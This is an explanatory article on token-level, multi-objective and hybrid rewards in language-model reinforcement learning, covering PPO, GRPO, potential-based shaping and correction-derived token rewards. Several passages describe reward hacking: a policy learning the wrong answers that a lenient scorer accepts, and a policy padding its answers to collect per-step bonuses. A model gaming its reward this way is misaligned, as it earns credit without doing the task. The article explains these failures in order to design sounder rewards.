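# Fine-grained rewards in language model training: token-level, multi-objective and hybrid rewards compared

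## How a language model learns from a single score

A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and then usually to imitate example answers that people wrote. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each answer usually gets a single score, called a sequence-level reward, however long it is.

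Fine-grained rewards provide more than a single score. Developers can score parts of an answer separately, score the same answer on several criteria, or combine different kinds of sources into a score, such as an automatic checker and a learned model. These methods all modify single-score training, so what they add depends on what a model can already learn from one score.

### Writing as a series of decisions

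In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and moves to a new state, collecting rewards along the way. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation in these terms. The state is the prompt plus all the text generated so far, and the action is the next token. The new state is the old one with that token added to the end, so the environment adds no randomness. The policy is the language model itself, which gives each possible next token a probability. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

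Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for an answer of $T$ tokens. The state before token $t$ is $(x, y_{<t})$, the policy $\pi$ assigns the token a probability $\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A coarser description treats the whole answer as one action with one reward. Theorists call such a one-decision problem a bandit, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contrasts the two views as trajectory-wise and token-wise. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, used the bandit description, in which the model receives a prompt, produces an answer and gets a reward, and the episode ends. The choice makes no difference for many purposes, but the bandit view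 leaves no way to ask which token deserved the credit, because the whole answer is a single action.

In games and robotics, reinforcement learning algorithms usually discount later rewards, so that a reward many steps away counts for less. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), virtually all training of language models on human feedback turns discounting off. This is because the single score applies to the complete answer, and there is no good reason to give the opening words a smaller share of it merely because they came first.

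### Where the score comes from

One source of the score is a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. People supply its training data by comparing answers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried asking for absolute scores and found that people struggled to make fine quantitative distinctions consistently. In their synthetic tests, comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores.

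Turning comparisons into scores takes a statistical assumption. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, under which the chance that a person prefers answer $y^w$ to answer $y^l$ depends only on the difference between their scores $r$:

$$P(y^w \succ y^l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^w) - r(x, y^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising the loss

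$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^w) - r(x, y^l)\big)\big]$$

where $y^w$ is the answer the person chose and $y^l$ the one they passed over. A pair that the reward model puts in the right order with a gap of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss. The same gap in the wrong order adds 2.13.

This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change its result. The InstructGPT team therefore had to choose a zero point, and they set it so that answers written by their labelers had an average score of zero. The score difference is also the log odds that a person will choose one answer over the other, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used the model's output directly as the reward. The preference data don't record which sentence in an answer decided the person's choice.

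The data are also noisy. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt and agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a separate experiment, reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of the labelers who had supplied their training data, and 69.6% accurate for other labelers. So the reward models predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have.

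The other main source of the score is a verifier, a program that checks an answer against a rule, a reference or a test. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) lists the common checks: matching a number or string, running unit tests on code, and using algebra software to decide whether two expressions are equivalent. The verifier returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This is still a standard reward in late 2026; *SkillForge* (2026), for example, trains agents on rewards of 0 or 1.

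Verifiers also make mistakes, mostly by rejecting correct answers. Tao and colleagues collected 750 responses to 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check. One rule-based checker accepted only 10.1% of the correct responses and another accepted 68.4%, and both accepted almost no wrong ones. A reward model with a lenient threshold accepted 91.7% of the correct responses but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. They chose these problems for their difficulty, so error rates on ordinary problems should be lower, but the direction of the errors matters for training because a heavily optimised policy will learn to produce the wrong answers that a lenient scorer accepts. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in ways that do not serve the reward's purpose. The survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, reports that the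 developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 kept reward models out of its reasoning stage for this reason and used them only later, for helpfulness and safety.

### How the score reaches the tokens

Whatever produced the score, the training algorithm has to turn it into changes in the probabilities of particular tokens. The common family of methods follows the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

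Here $A_t$ is the advantage, a measure of how much better token $t$ was than expected. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in that context, a negative one makes it less likely, and a zero advantage has no effect. With only one score for $T$ tokens, the algorithm needs a rule for assigning an advantage to each token. The two best-known algorithms use different rules.

**PPO.** Proximal policy optimization, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, needs a reward at every step. As Zhong and colleagues describe, common implementations put the whole score $R(x,y)$ on the last token and give the earlier tokens nothing except a penalty:

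$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} & t < T \\[2ex] R(x,y) - \beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} & t = T \end{cases}$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy gives a token probability 0.4 where the reference model gave it 0.1. The penalty is then $0.1 \times \log 4$, or about 0.14. If the probability had instead fallen from 0.4 to 0.1, the term would be a bonus of the same size. Averaged over the text that the policy writes, however, the term is never a bonus, and it is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. The log ratios for the tokens in an answer add up to the log ratio for the whole answer, which is the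 form Ziegler and colleagues used for the penalty.

The main purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy's answers close to those in the reward model's training data, because the reward model's scores are meaningful only for such answers, as both Ziegler and colleagues and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explain. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments on writing style, people judged only the style, and the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic.

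PPO then spreads the final score backwards through the answer using a value model, a second network that predicts at each point how much reward is still to come. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of an answer that scores 0.73, for which the value model predicts 0.45, 0.55, 0.62, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.73. Ignoring the penalty, one way to get advantages is to subtract each prediction from the final score, which gives 0.28, 0.18, 0.11, 0.05, 0.02 and 0. Another is to subtract each prediction from the next one, and the last prediction from the final score, which gives 0.10, 0.07, 0.06, 0.03, 0.02 and 0. In practice, PPO usually blends the two using generalized advantage estimation.

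So PPO gives the tokens of one answer different advantages, even though the answer received only one score. These differences are only as accurate as the value model's predictions, which were also learned from final scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that when only the last token is scored, it may be hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token. The value model is also typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantially to the memory and compute that training needs.

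**GRPO.** Group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without the value model. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers (64 in the original experiments). The algorithm compares each answer's score $R_i$ with the rest of its group,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

and gives this one number to every token of answer $i$. The drift penalty moves out of the reward and into a separate term of the training loss, so it no longer affects the advantages. Many developers now omit it. Wang and colleagues mention the reasoning models OLMo 3 and Magistral as cases. One plausible reason is that a verifier, unlike a reward model, has no training data for the policy to stray from.

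### Four answers to one problem

Suppose a prompt asks how many pencils a shop has if it has three boxes of 12 and five loose pencils. The policy writes four answers, and a verifier checks the final number in each, giving two answers a reward of 1 and the other two a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the population standard deviation, which Wang and colleagues' formula uses, is also 0.5.

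| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 36, and 36 + 5 = 41 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 3 × 12 = 36, and 36 + 5 = 42 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 + 12 = 15, and 15 + 5 = 20 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 12 + 12 + 12 = 36, and 36 + 5 = 41 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

In the second answer, the first step is right and only the final sum is wrong, yet the tokens of "3 × 12 = 36" get −1, just like the mistaken "42". *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) makes the general point that all tokens in an answer receive the same global credit.

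A policy can learn from a single score per answer because it writes many answers, and the errors in credit tend to cancel. The first and second answers open with the same step, so its tokens get +1 from one and −1 from the other, and the two cancel if the answers are equally long. The tokens "42" and "3 + 12" appear only in failed answers, so training makes them less likely. Over thousands of samples, a step that helps will appear more often in answers that pass, and its probability will rise. However, *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) points out that using one advantage for all tokens can increase the variance of the gradient, which means training needs more samples to make the same progress.

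The advantages of ±1 also depend on an even split between passes and failures. If only one of the four answers had passed, its tokens would have received +1.73 and those of the other three −0.58. If all four had passed, or all four had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages in groups where nearly all the answers pass or nearly all fail. Some variants of GRPO leave the division out. Standard GRPO also averages over the tokens within each answer, so a token in a 50-token answer carries ten times the weight of a token in a 500-token answer with the same advantage.

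### Three questions about any reward

In the pencil example, a verifier scored the whole answer on one criterion, whether the final number was right. Developers can change what produces the score, how much of the answer each score covers, or which criteria it measures, without changing the other two.

Token-level rewards change which parts of an answer the score applies to, and could penalize "42" without penalizing "3 × 12 = 36". Rewards can also apply to larger units, such as sentences or reasoning steps. Some methods add new information about the parts of an answer, while others only redistribute the score it already has. Potential-based shaping, for instance, redistributes the score by adding rewards in a way that leaves the best policy unchanged.

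Multi-objective rewards give an answer separate scores for several criteria, such as correctness, clarity and brevity. Most methods then add these scores into one number, so the total doesn't show which criterion the answer failed.

Hybrid rewards combine more than one kind of source, typically a verifier and a reward model, and both may evaluate the same thing. In Tao and colleagues' work, for example, the reward model helps grade mathematical answers that the verifier can only pass or fail.

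Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) separated the first two questions in an early study, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, which distinguished the density of a reward from the category of error it covers. In an experiment on toxic language, they scored a single criterion after every sentence. In another, on long answers to questions, they used three reward models, each for a different kind of error, which scored parts of sentences, whole sentences and whole answers respectively. When a token-level reward beats a sequence-level one, the gain may come from the finer placement or from a better-informed source. Telling these apart requires an experiment that holds the source fixed.

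### "Dense" and "hybrid"

Researchers use "dense" and "sparse" in ways that mix up these questions. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) and *SCAR* (2025), a dense reward is one that arrives at many places in the answer. Tao and colleagues also call a reward model's score of a whole answer dense, because it can take many values, while a verifier's score can take only two. "Sparse" can therefore mean either that a reward comes only at the end or that it is only pass or fail. A reward model's single score of 0.73 is sparse in the first sense but dense in the second, because it arrives at one place but could have taken many values. From here on, "dense" describes a reward that arrives at many places in the answer, and "graded" describes one that can take many values.

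"Hybrid" also has several meanings. Tao and colleagues use it for a verifier combined with a reward model. Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, uses it for a schedule that shifts during training between a pass-or-fail reward and a graded one built from hand-written formulas. Wang and colleagues use it for a method that switches between reinforcement learning and imitation of example answers, depending on how often the policy succeeds. Below, a hybrid reward is one that combines different kinds of source, whatever the schedule.

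## What it means to reward a single token

Researchers use "token-level" to describe rewards, values and advantages. All three assign a number to every token of an answer, but they measure different things and can differ in sign for the same token.

A token-level reward is a judgement on the token. It is part of the goal of training, because the policy learns to make its total reward as large as possible. A value is a forecast of the total reward that the policy can expect from this point on. An advantage is the change in that forecast when the policy writes the token. The standard definitions appear in the work of Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. When only the finished answer gets a score $R$, they reduce to

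$$V_t = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) \mid x, y_{\le t}\big], \qquad A_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$$

$V_0$ is the expected score from the prompt alone, and $V_T$ is the final score. If tokens also have their own rewards, $V_t$ covers only the rewards still to come, and the advantage becomes $r_t + V_t - V_{t-1}$.

In the failed pencil answer, "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 + 5 = 42", the product is correct but the sum is wrong. Suppose the policy solves this problem 50% of the time, 80% of the time once it has written the correct product, and never after writing 42. The product then has an advantage of +0.3 and the faulty sum an advantage of −0.8. The verifier scores only the final number, so it gives the product a reward of 0, while a teacher marking each step would give the product full marks.

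The two advantages add up to −0.5, which is the final score minus the starting expectation. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, treat this difference, $R - V_0$, as a fixed amount of credit that a training algorithm has to divide among the tokens. In their view, GRPO gives every token equal credit and so in effect holds the expectation at $V_0$ throughout the answer.

A token's value can be very far from a judgement of its quality. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave every token before the end of an answer the same small penalty, $-(1-\gamma)$, and trained a model to predict the discounted total still to come. With $n$ tokens left, that total is $-(1-\gamma^{n})$. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, it is about −0.63 with 100 tokens left and −0.10 with ten left. Although the penalty is constant, the value changes because it depends on how much text remains. A jump in the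 value marks a token that made the answer likely to be longer or shorter, whether or not that token was a good choice.

### One score copied to every token

The simplest policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, samples answers from the current policy and multiplies the gradient of each answer's log probability by its score. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log is a sum:

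$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The middle expression treats the answer as one action, and the last one treats every token as an action and gives each the full score. Both give the same gradient because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For example, a two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 has a probability of 0.1, and log 0.1 equals log 0.5 plus log 0.2. Copying a sequence-level score onto the tokens therefore doesn't make the reward more detailed.

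The copied score is a multiplier here. If a developer instead entered it as a reward at each token and the algorithm summed them, a 200-token answer with a score of 0.5 would receive a total reward of 100 and a 400-token answer with the same score would receive 200, so training would favour longer answers.

The equality also requires samples from the current policy. PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch of answers, so they use the ratio of new to old probabilities to correct for changes in the policy since it generated the batch. If each token in a 100-token answer has become 1% more probable, the ratio for each token is 1.01, but the ratio for the whole answer is $1.01^{100}$, or about 2.7. A typical limit on the ratio, from 0.8 to 1.2, would not affect the token-level updates but would cut off an update based on the whole answer. Token-level and sequence-level versions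 of these algorithms can therefore behave differently even with the same score.

He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, prove a stronger result. If each token has an unknown true reward, and the score of the whole answer is the sum of these rewards, then training on the whole score gives, on average, the same gradient as training on the true token rewards. The policy's choice of a token can't affect the rewards of earlier tokens, so including them in the multiplier adds noise, which can be large, but doesn't bias the gradient. He, Xia and colleagues expect smoother gradients from PPO, which estimates a separate expectation at each point in the text, than from GRPO.

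They also consider a detector that finds the exact position of an error. Developers can add its penalty to the score of the whole answer or place it where the error occurred. The two options are equivalent in theory, though He and colleagues think exact placement may help early in training. Either way, the total reward includes information that the original score lacked, which can change what the policy learns.

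### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards along the way is an old idea, and it is well known that an agent may collect them without reaching the goal. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described training an agent to ride a bicycle, with a reward for driving toward a goal and no penalty for driving away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of positions, where each move loses 1 point and each move toward the goal also earns 3. One move forward and one back yield 2 − 1 = 1 point, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough can collect more than the 100 points for arriving.

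Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. Choose any function $\Phi$, called the potential, that gives each state a number. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In the bicycle example, a move forward now earns an extra 3 and a move back costs an extra 3, so a round trip gains nothing from the shaping. Ng and colleagues proved that such additions preserve the best policy. Apart from rescaling the rewards, they also proved that any other change could lead to a worse policy, unless one makes further assumptions about the task.

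In text generation, the state is the text so far and $\gamma$ is usually 1. Write $\Phi_t$ for the potential after $t$ tokens and $R$ for the sum of the original rewards. The shaped rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(r_t + \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}\big) = R + \Phi_T - \Phi_0$$

because every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. $\Phi_0$ depends only on the prompt, so it can't affect which answer is best. $\Phi_T$ depends on the finished answer, so it can. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, their shaped totals are 110 and 1,000, so the worthless ending wins. Setting the potential of every final state to zero solves the problem.

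Suppose a scorer rates an answer about boiling eggs as the policy writes it. The rating rises from 0 to 0.2 with the opening remark and to 0.7 with the cooking times, then falls to 0.5 with a digression at the end. The final score is 0.5. With the ratings as potentials, and zero at the end, the rewards are:

| Part | Rating of the text so far | Original reward | Shaping term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
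| Opening remark | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 − 0 = +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Cooking times | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 − 0.2 = +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Digression | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 − 0.7 = −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Whole answer | | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each part's reward is the change in the rating it caused, and the changes add up to the final 0.5. If a developer kept the final reward and also left the last potential at 0.5, the total would be 1.0. Doubling every score this way would not change which answer is best. But if the ratings came from a different model than the final score, the policy would be trained to maximize a mixture of the two. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses differences like these as token rewards, with a reward model rating the text after every token. The token rewards add up to the final score minus the rating of the prompt alone.

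In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same arithmetic to conversations. They trained a model to settle everyday plans with a partner, such as which of two colleagues should present to a client, where each side knows facts that the other doesn't. After each turn, they asked the model what plan it would record, and a program checked the plan. A plan that fits the facts has a potential of 0.25. It gains another 0.10 if the plan from a parallel conversation, in which one hidden fact is different, would not fit. The potential is zero at the start and at the end, so the last turn earns the final reward minus the credit already given. If a question raises the potential from 0 to 0.35, and the conversation ends in full success with a reward of 1, the question earns 0.35 and the last turn earns 0.65.

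Their model succeeded on 28.3% of 240 test tasks. With the same final reward and number of training conversations, PPO reached 25.0% and GRPO 26.3%. The lead over PPO is eight tasks, which is too few to rule out luck.

The theorem holds for any potential, including a bad one. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, rely on this to train agents on robotics tasks with potentials learned from a small, error-prone model that compares images. The model's mistakes can reduce the speed-up from shaping, but they don't change which policy is best. Training may still not reach that policy. As a precaution, they keep the potential below 0.9 when the reward for success is 1, so that the shaped reward for finishing stays positive.

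### Redistribution subtracts a baseline

Shaping preserves more than the best policy. Without discounting, it also leaves the average update unchanged at every point in training. A token can't influence the rewards before it, so the basic algorithm can multiply its gradient by the total reward from that token onward. With a single original reward at the end, and $\Phi_T = 0$, that total is

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} \big(r_k + \Phi_k - \Phi_{k-1}\big) = R - \Phi_{t-1}$$

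For the egg answer, the multipliers are 0.5 for the opening, 0.3 for the cooking times and −0.2 for the digression. The cooking times earned +0.5, but their multiplier also includes the −0.2 from the digression that followed.

The subtracted number, $\Phi_{t-1}$, depends only on the text before token $t$. Theorists call such a number a baseline, and its average effect on the gradient is zero:

$$\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid s)\, \Phi(s)\, \nabla \log \pi(v \mid s) = \Phi(s)\, \nabla \sum_{v} \pi(v \mid s) = \Phi(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

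The sum runs over every token $v$ that the policy could write next. Their probabilities always add up to 1, so adding the same reward to all of them has no net effect. Schulman and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the definition of the advantage. Shaping lowers the value of a state and the value of every action in that state by $\Phi$, so the advantage, which is the difference between the two, doesn't change.

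Any gain from redistributing a score in this way must therefore come from lower variance, from discounting or from easier value prediction.

When the potential is close to the expected final score, $R - \Phi_{t-1}$ is usually small, so variance falls and training needs fewer samples. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) similarly argues that token rewards measured against an earlier checkpoint of the model narrow the range of returns and so steady the updates. A bad potential increases variance. If the scorer had rated the egg answer 5 after the cooking times, the digression's multiplier would have been −4.5, and the algorithm would have needed many samples to average this out. Standard GRPO gains nothing from redistribution because it uses only the total for each answer.

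PPO's generalized advantage estimation discounts later rewards and prediction errors using a setting called $\lambda$, which He and colleagues say usually ranges from 0.9 to 0.95. At 0.95, a reward or error 100 tokens later has a weight of about 0.6%. A final score therefore reaches the early tokens mainly through the value model's predictions, which are poor at the start of training, whereas redistributed rewards reach them immediately. The next table treats each part of the egg answer as one step and gives the advantages when an untrained value model predicts 0 everywhere.

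| Part | Single score, λ = 1 | Redistributed, λ = 1 | Single score, λ = 0 | Redistributed, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening remark | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Cooking times | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Digression | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the two versions differ only by a baseline. At $\lambda = 0$ the single score gives all the credit to the digression, while the redistributed score gives most of it to the cooking times. Redistribution is an improvement only if the ratings are good forecasts, because below $\lambda = 1$ errors in the potential no longer cancel and can bias the updates. Schulman and colleagues also showed that generalized advantage estimation is a kind of shaping, with the value model's predictions as the potential, so PPO already does part of what redistribution would do.

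The potential makes value prediction easier by providing a starting estimate. Q-learning, for example, is an algorithm that stores estimates of how much reward each action will bring. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that shaping has exactly the same effect on Q-learning as adding the potential to the initial estimates. In PPO, the value model only has to learn the difference between the potential and the true expectation, so a good potential should help most early in the value model's training.

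The experiments with RED fit this analysis. Li, Li and colleagues found smaller gains with RLOO than with PPO. RLOO compares each answer with the average of the others. They attributed the smaller gains to RLOO's dependence on the quality of its samples, but RLOO also has no value model whose predictions could improve. In robotics, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that a humanoid robot's training converged only marginally faster with potential-based shaping than with ordinary shaping, but was much less sensitive to the scale of the added rewards.

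The baseline argument requires each token's reward to depend only on the text up to that token. Some methods divide the score among the tokens after the policy has finished the answer. The amount they subtract at a token can then depend on that token and later ones, so it is no longer a baseline, and the average gradient can change even though the token rewards still add up to the final score.

### Bonuses for every step

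Bonuses for correct steps add up rather than cancel. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0.1 for each correct step. A three-step solution that reaches the right answer gets 1.3. A solution that makes 20 true but useless statements and then gives the wrong answer gets 2.0. The policy that maximizes this reward would pad its answers up to the length limit.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, saw this in practice when they had language models write reward functions for small grid-world games. One of the two most common faults was "reward flooding", which they checked for automatically by looking for agents that collected high rewards but rarely completed the task. They warn that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. Giving a bonus only once stops it from accumulating, but can still change which course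 of action is best.

A constant penalty per token has the reverse effect and favours short answers. Zhang and colleagues describe how to avoid this with their length model by using its predictions as a potential, so that the preference for brevity cancels. Sometimes developers want to reward steps for their own sake, for instance because people will read the working. The bonus is then part of the goal, and its size determines how many steps are worth as much as one correct answer.

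### Tokens that are hard to judge

A judge can't assess the word "not" on its own, because the sentence doesn't yet make a claim. In an answer about a medicine, "this drug is not" might continue with "safe in pregnancy", which could be true, or with "addictive", which could be false. The value at "not" is still well defined, because it averages over the continuations that the policy would write. If 50% of continuations were correct before the word and 70% are correct after it, "not" has an advantage of +0.2. Writing "addictive" next has an advantage of −0.7, because the share of correct continuations falls from 70% to zero.

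These numbers depend on the policy as much as on the word. As training makes false continuations rarer, the same "not" in the same place will get different credit. A reward model can also rate the unfinished sentence, but there is little reason to trust that rating if the model learned only from comparisons of finished answers. Other words determine much of the answer. In Li, Li and colleagues' example of a yes-or-no question about who created Mickey Mouse, the opening "Yes" gets the largest share of the reward.

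Many tokens are only fragments of words or numbers. Suppose the policy writes the pencil count as 42, using the tokens "4" and "2", when the right answer is 41. The advantage can differ between the two digits, but a person marking the answer would mark the whole number. Copying that mark to both tokens penalizes the correct "4", and if the algorithm adds up the rewards, a word made of four tokens counts four times. The harm is smaller when the rest of a word is almost certain once it has begun, because the gradient of a token's log probability is close to zero when its probability is close to 1, so the multiplier has little effect. Scoring words, phrases or sentences as units avoids the problem.

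Errors that the policy later repairs are harder to score. Suppose the policy writes "3 × 12 = 38, no, 36, and 36 + 5 = 41", and its chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.2 after the mistake, then rises to 0.9 after the correction and to 1 after the final sum. The advantages are −0.3, +0.7 and +0.1.

The mistake and the correction together earn +0.4, which is what the policy would have earned by writing 36 straight away, if that also left it with a 0.9 chance of success. So the +0.7 gives the policy no incentive to make mistakes in order to correct them. Wiewiora makes the general point that potential-based shaping gives no net benefit for going through a cycle of states. A separate bonus for corrections would create the incentive, much as the bicycle's reward for moving forward did. A separate penalty for every false statement would rank the corrected answer below one with no mistakes. That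 may suit a text for publication, but it could discourage a model from trying out ideas and revising them while it reasons.

### Many token rewards fit the same judgements

People's choices between finished answers carry information only about totals. The egg answer's 0.5 could be the sum of +0.2, +0.5 and −0.2, of 0, 0 and 0.5, or of +10, −10 and 0.5, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same choices in each case. Collecting more comparisons like these doesn't show which split is right, because any potential that ends at zero cancels out in every comparison.

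For text, the reverse is also true. If two sets of token rewards have the same total for every possible answer, and each reward depends only on the text up to its token, then the two sets differ only by potential-based shaping. The potential is $\Phi_t$, the difference between their running totals after $t$ tokens. It is a function of the state because the text so far determines both running totals, and it is zero at the end because the final totals are equal.

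The same freedom appears in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, derive the token reward

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + V^*_{t-1} - V^*_t$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the given preferences and $V^*_t$ is its expected future return after $t$ tokens. Over a whole answer, the $V^*$ terms collapse into a single number for the prompt, which is the same for both answers in a comparison. The comparisons therefore can't determine the $V^*$ terms, and Yang and colleagues use the log ratio alone as the token reward. It is a convenient choice, but other choices fit the comparisons equally well.

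*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) studies this kind of ambiguity in general and concludes that whether it is a problem depends on what the reward is used for. It is harmless when the aim is to find the best policy, since potentials leave that unchanged, but it matters when the aim is to rank tokens. Yang and colleagues trained on only 30% of the tokens, choosing those with the highest log ratios in preferred answers and the lowest in rejected ones, and a different potential would have led them to choose different tokens.

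Their method beat the alternatives they tested, so the log ratio is a useful guide, but this doesn't show that the selected tokens decided people's preferences. They also report that in preferred answers from one dataset, 35.6% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the reward. GPT-4 assigned those rewards, so the figure depends on how it divided the credit. Narrowing down how credit should be divided takes evidence about individual parts of an answer, such as a reader marking a sentence as false or a program checking an intermediate result.

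## Methods for computing token-level rewards

Annotators rarely grade an answer word by word, but a correction gives much the same information because it shows which words had to change. Other methods collect no new judgements and instead compute token rewards from an existing model, either a reward model or a policy trained on preferences. The methods can assign very different rewards to the same text. Suppose a prompt asks for the three most abundant elements in the Earth's crust, and the policy answers "Oxygen, silicon and iron", when the third should be aluminium.

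### Labels from corrections

In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) took the less preferred answer from each pair in an existing preference dataset and had Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, improve it with as few changes as possible. In their example, the answer says "iron" where it should say "aluminium", so the edit would replace that word and leave the rest alone. The original and edited answers form a new pair, and the differences between them show where the fault is.

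Their reward model gives every token a score $r_t$, and the average of these scores serves as the answer's score in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the two answers are equally long and the unedited tokens keep the same scores, those tokens cancel and the loss becomes

$$L \approx -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t \in U} r_t^{\text{edited}} - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t \in U} r_t^{\text{original}}\right)\right]$$

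where $U$ is the set of edited positions. Training therefore raises the score of "aluminium" and lowers that of "iron". Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that this way of allocating rewards works.

Averaging also leaves the zero point of the token scores undetermined, because adding 0.1 to every token's score raises both answers' averages by 0.1 and doesn't affect the comparison between them. But PPO sums token rewards, so a poorly placed zero point would teach the policy to pad its answers or cut them short.

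Claude compared the answers of a trained 7-billion-parameter model with those of an older OpenAI model. When trained on the edited data, the model won 51.6% of comparisons with token-level rewards and 51.2% with an ordinary sequence-level reward. PPO on the original data won 46.5%, a figure Xu and colleagues took from earlier work. Nearly all of the 5.1-point gain came with the edited data, and the remaining 0.4 points are well within the 1.8-point margin of error. PPO with token-level rewards also reached its best performance in two hours instead of four, but that comparison changed both the data and the placement of the reward.

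*TLCR* (2024) keeps the edits but replaces fixed labels with graded ones. GPT-4 reads both answers in a preference pair and corrects the rejected one. A program then finds the smallest set of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the original into the correction. Tokens that the edit removed or replaced count as negative, new tokens as positive, and the rest as neutral. A second model, the discriminator, learns to predict the probability $D_t$ that a token is positive given the text before it, with a target of 0.5 for neutral tokens. The reward is

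$$r_t = 2D_t - 1$$

so a token with a 10% chance of being positive gets −0.8, and one with a 45% chance gets −0.1.

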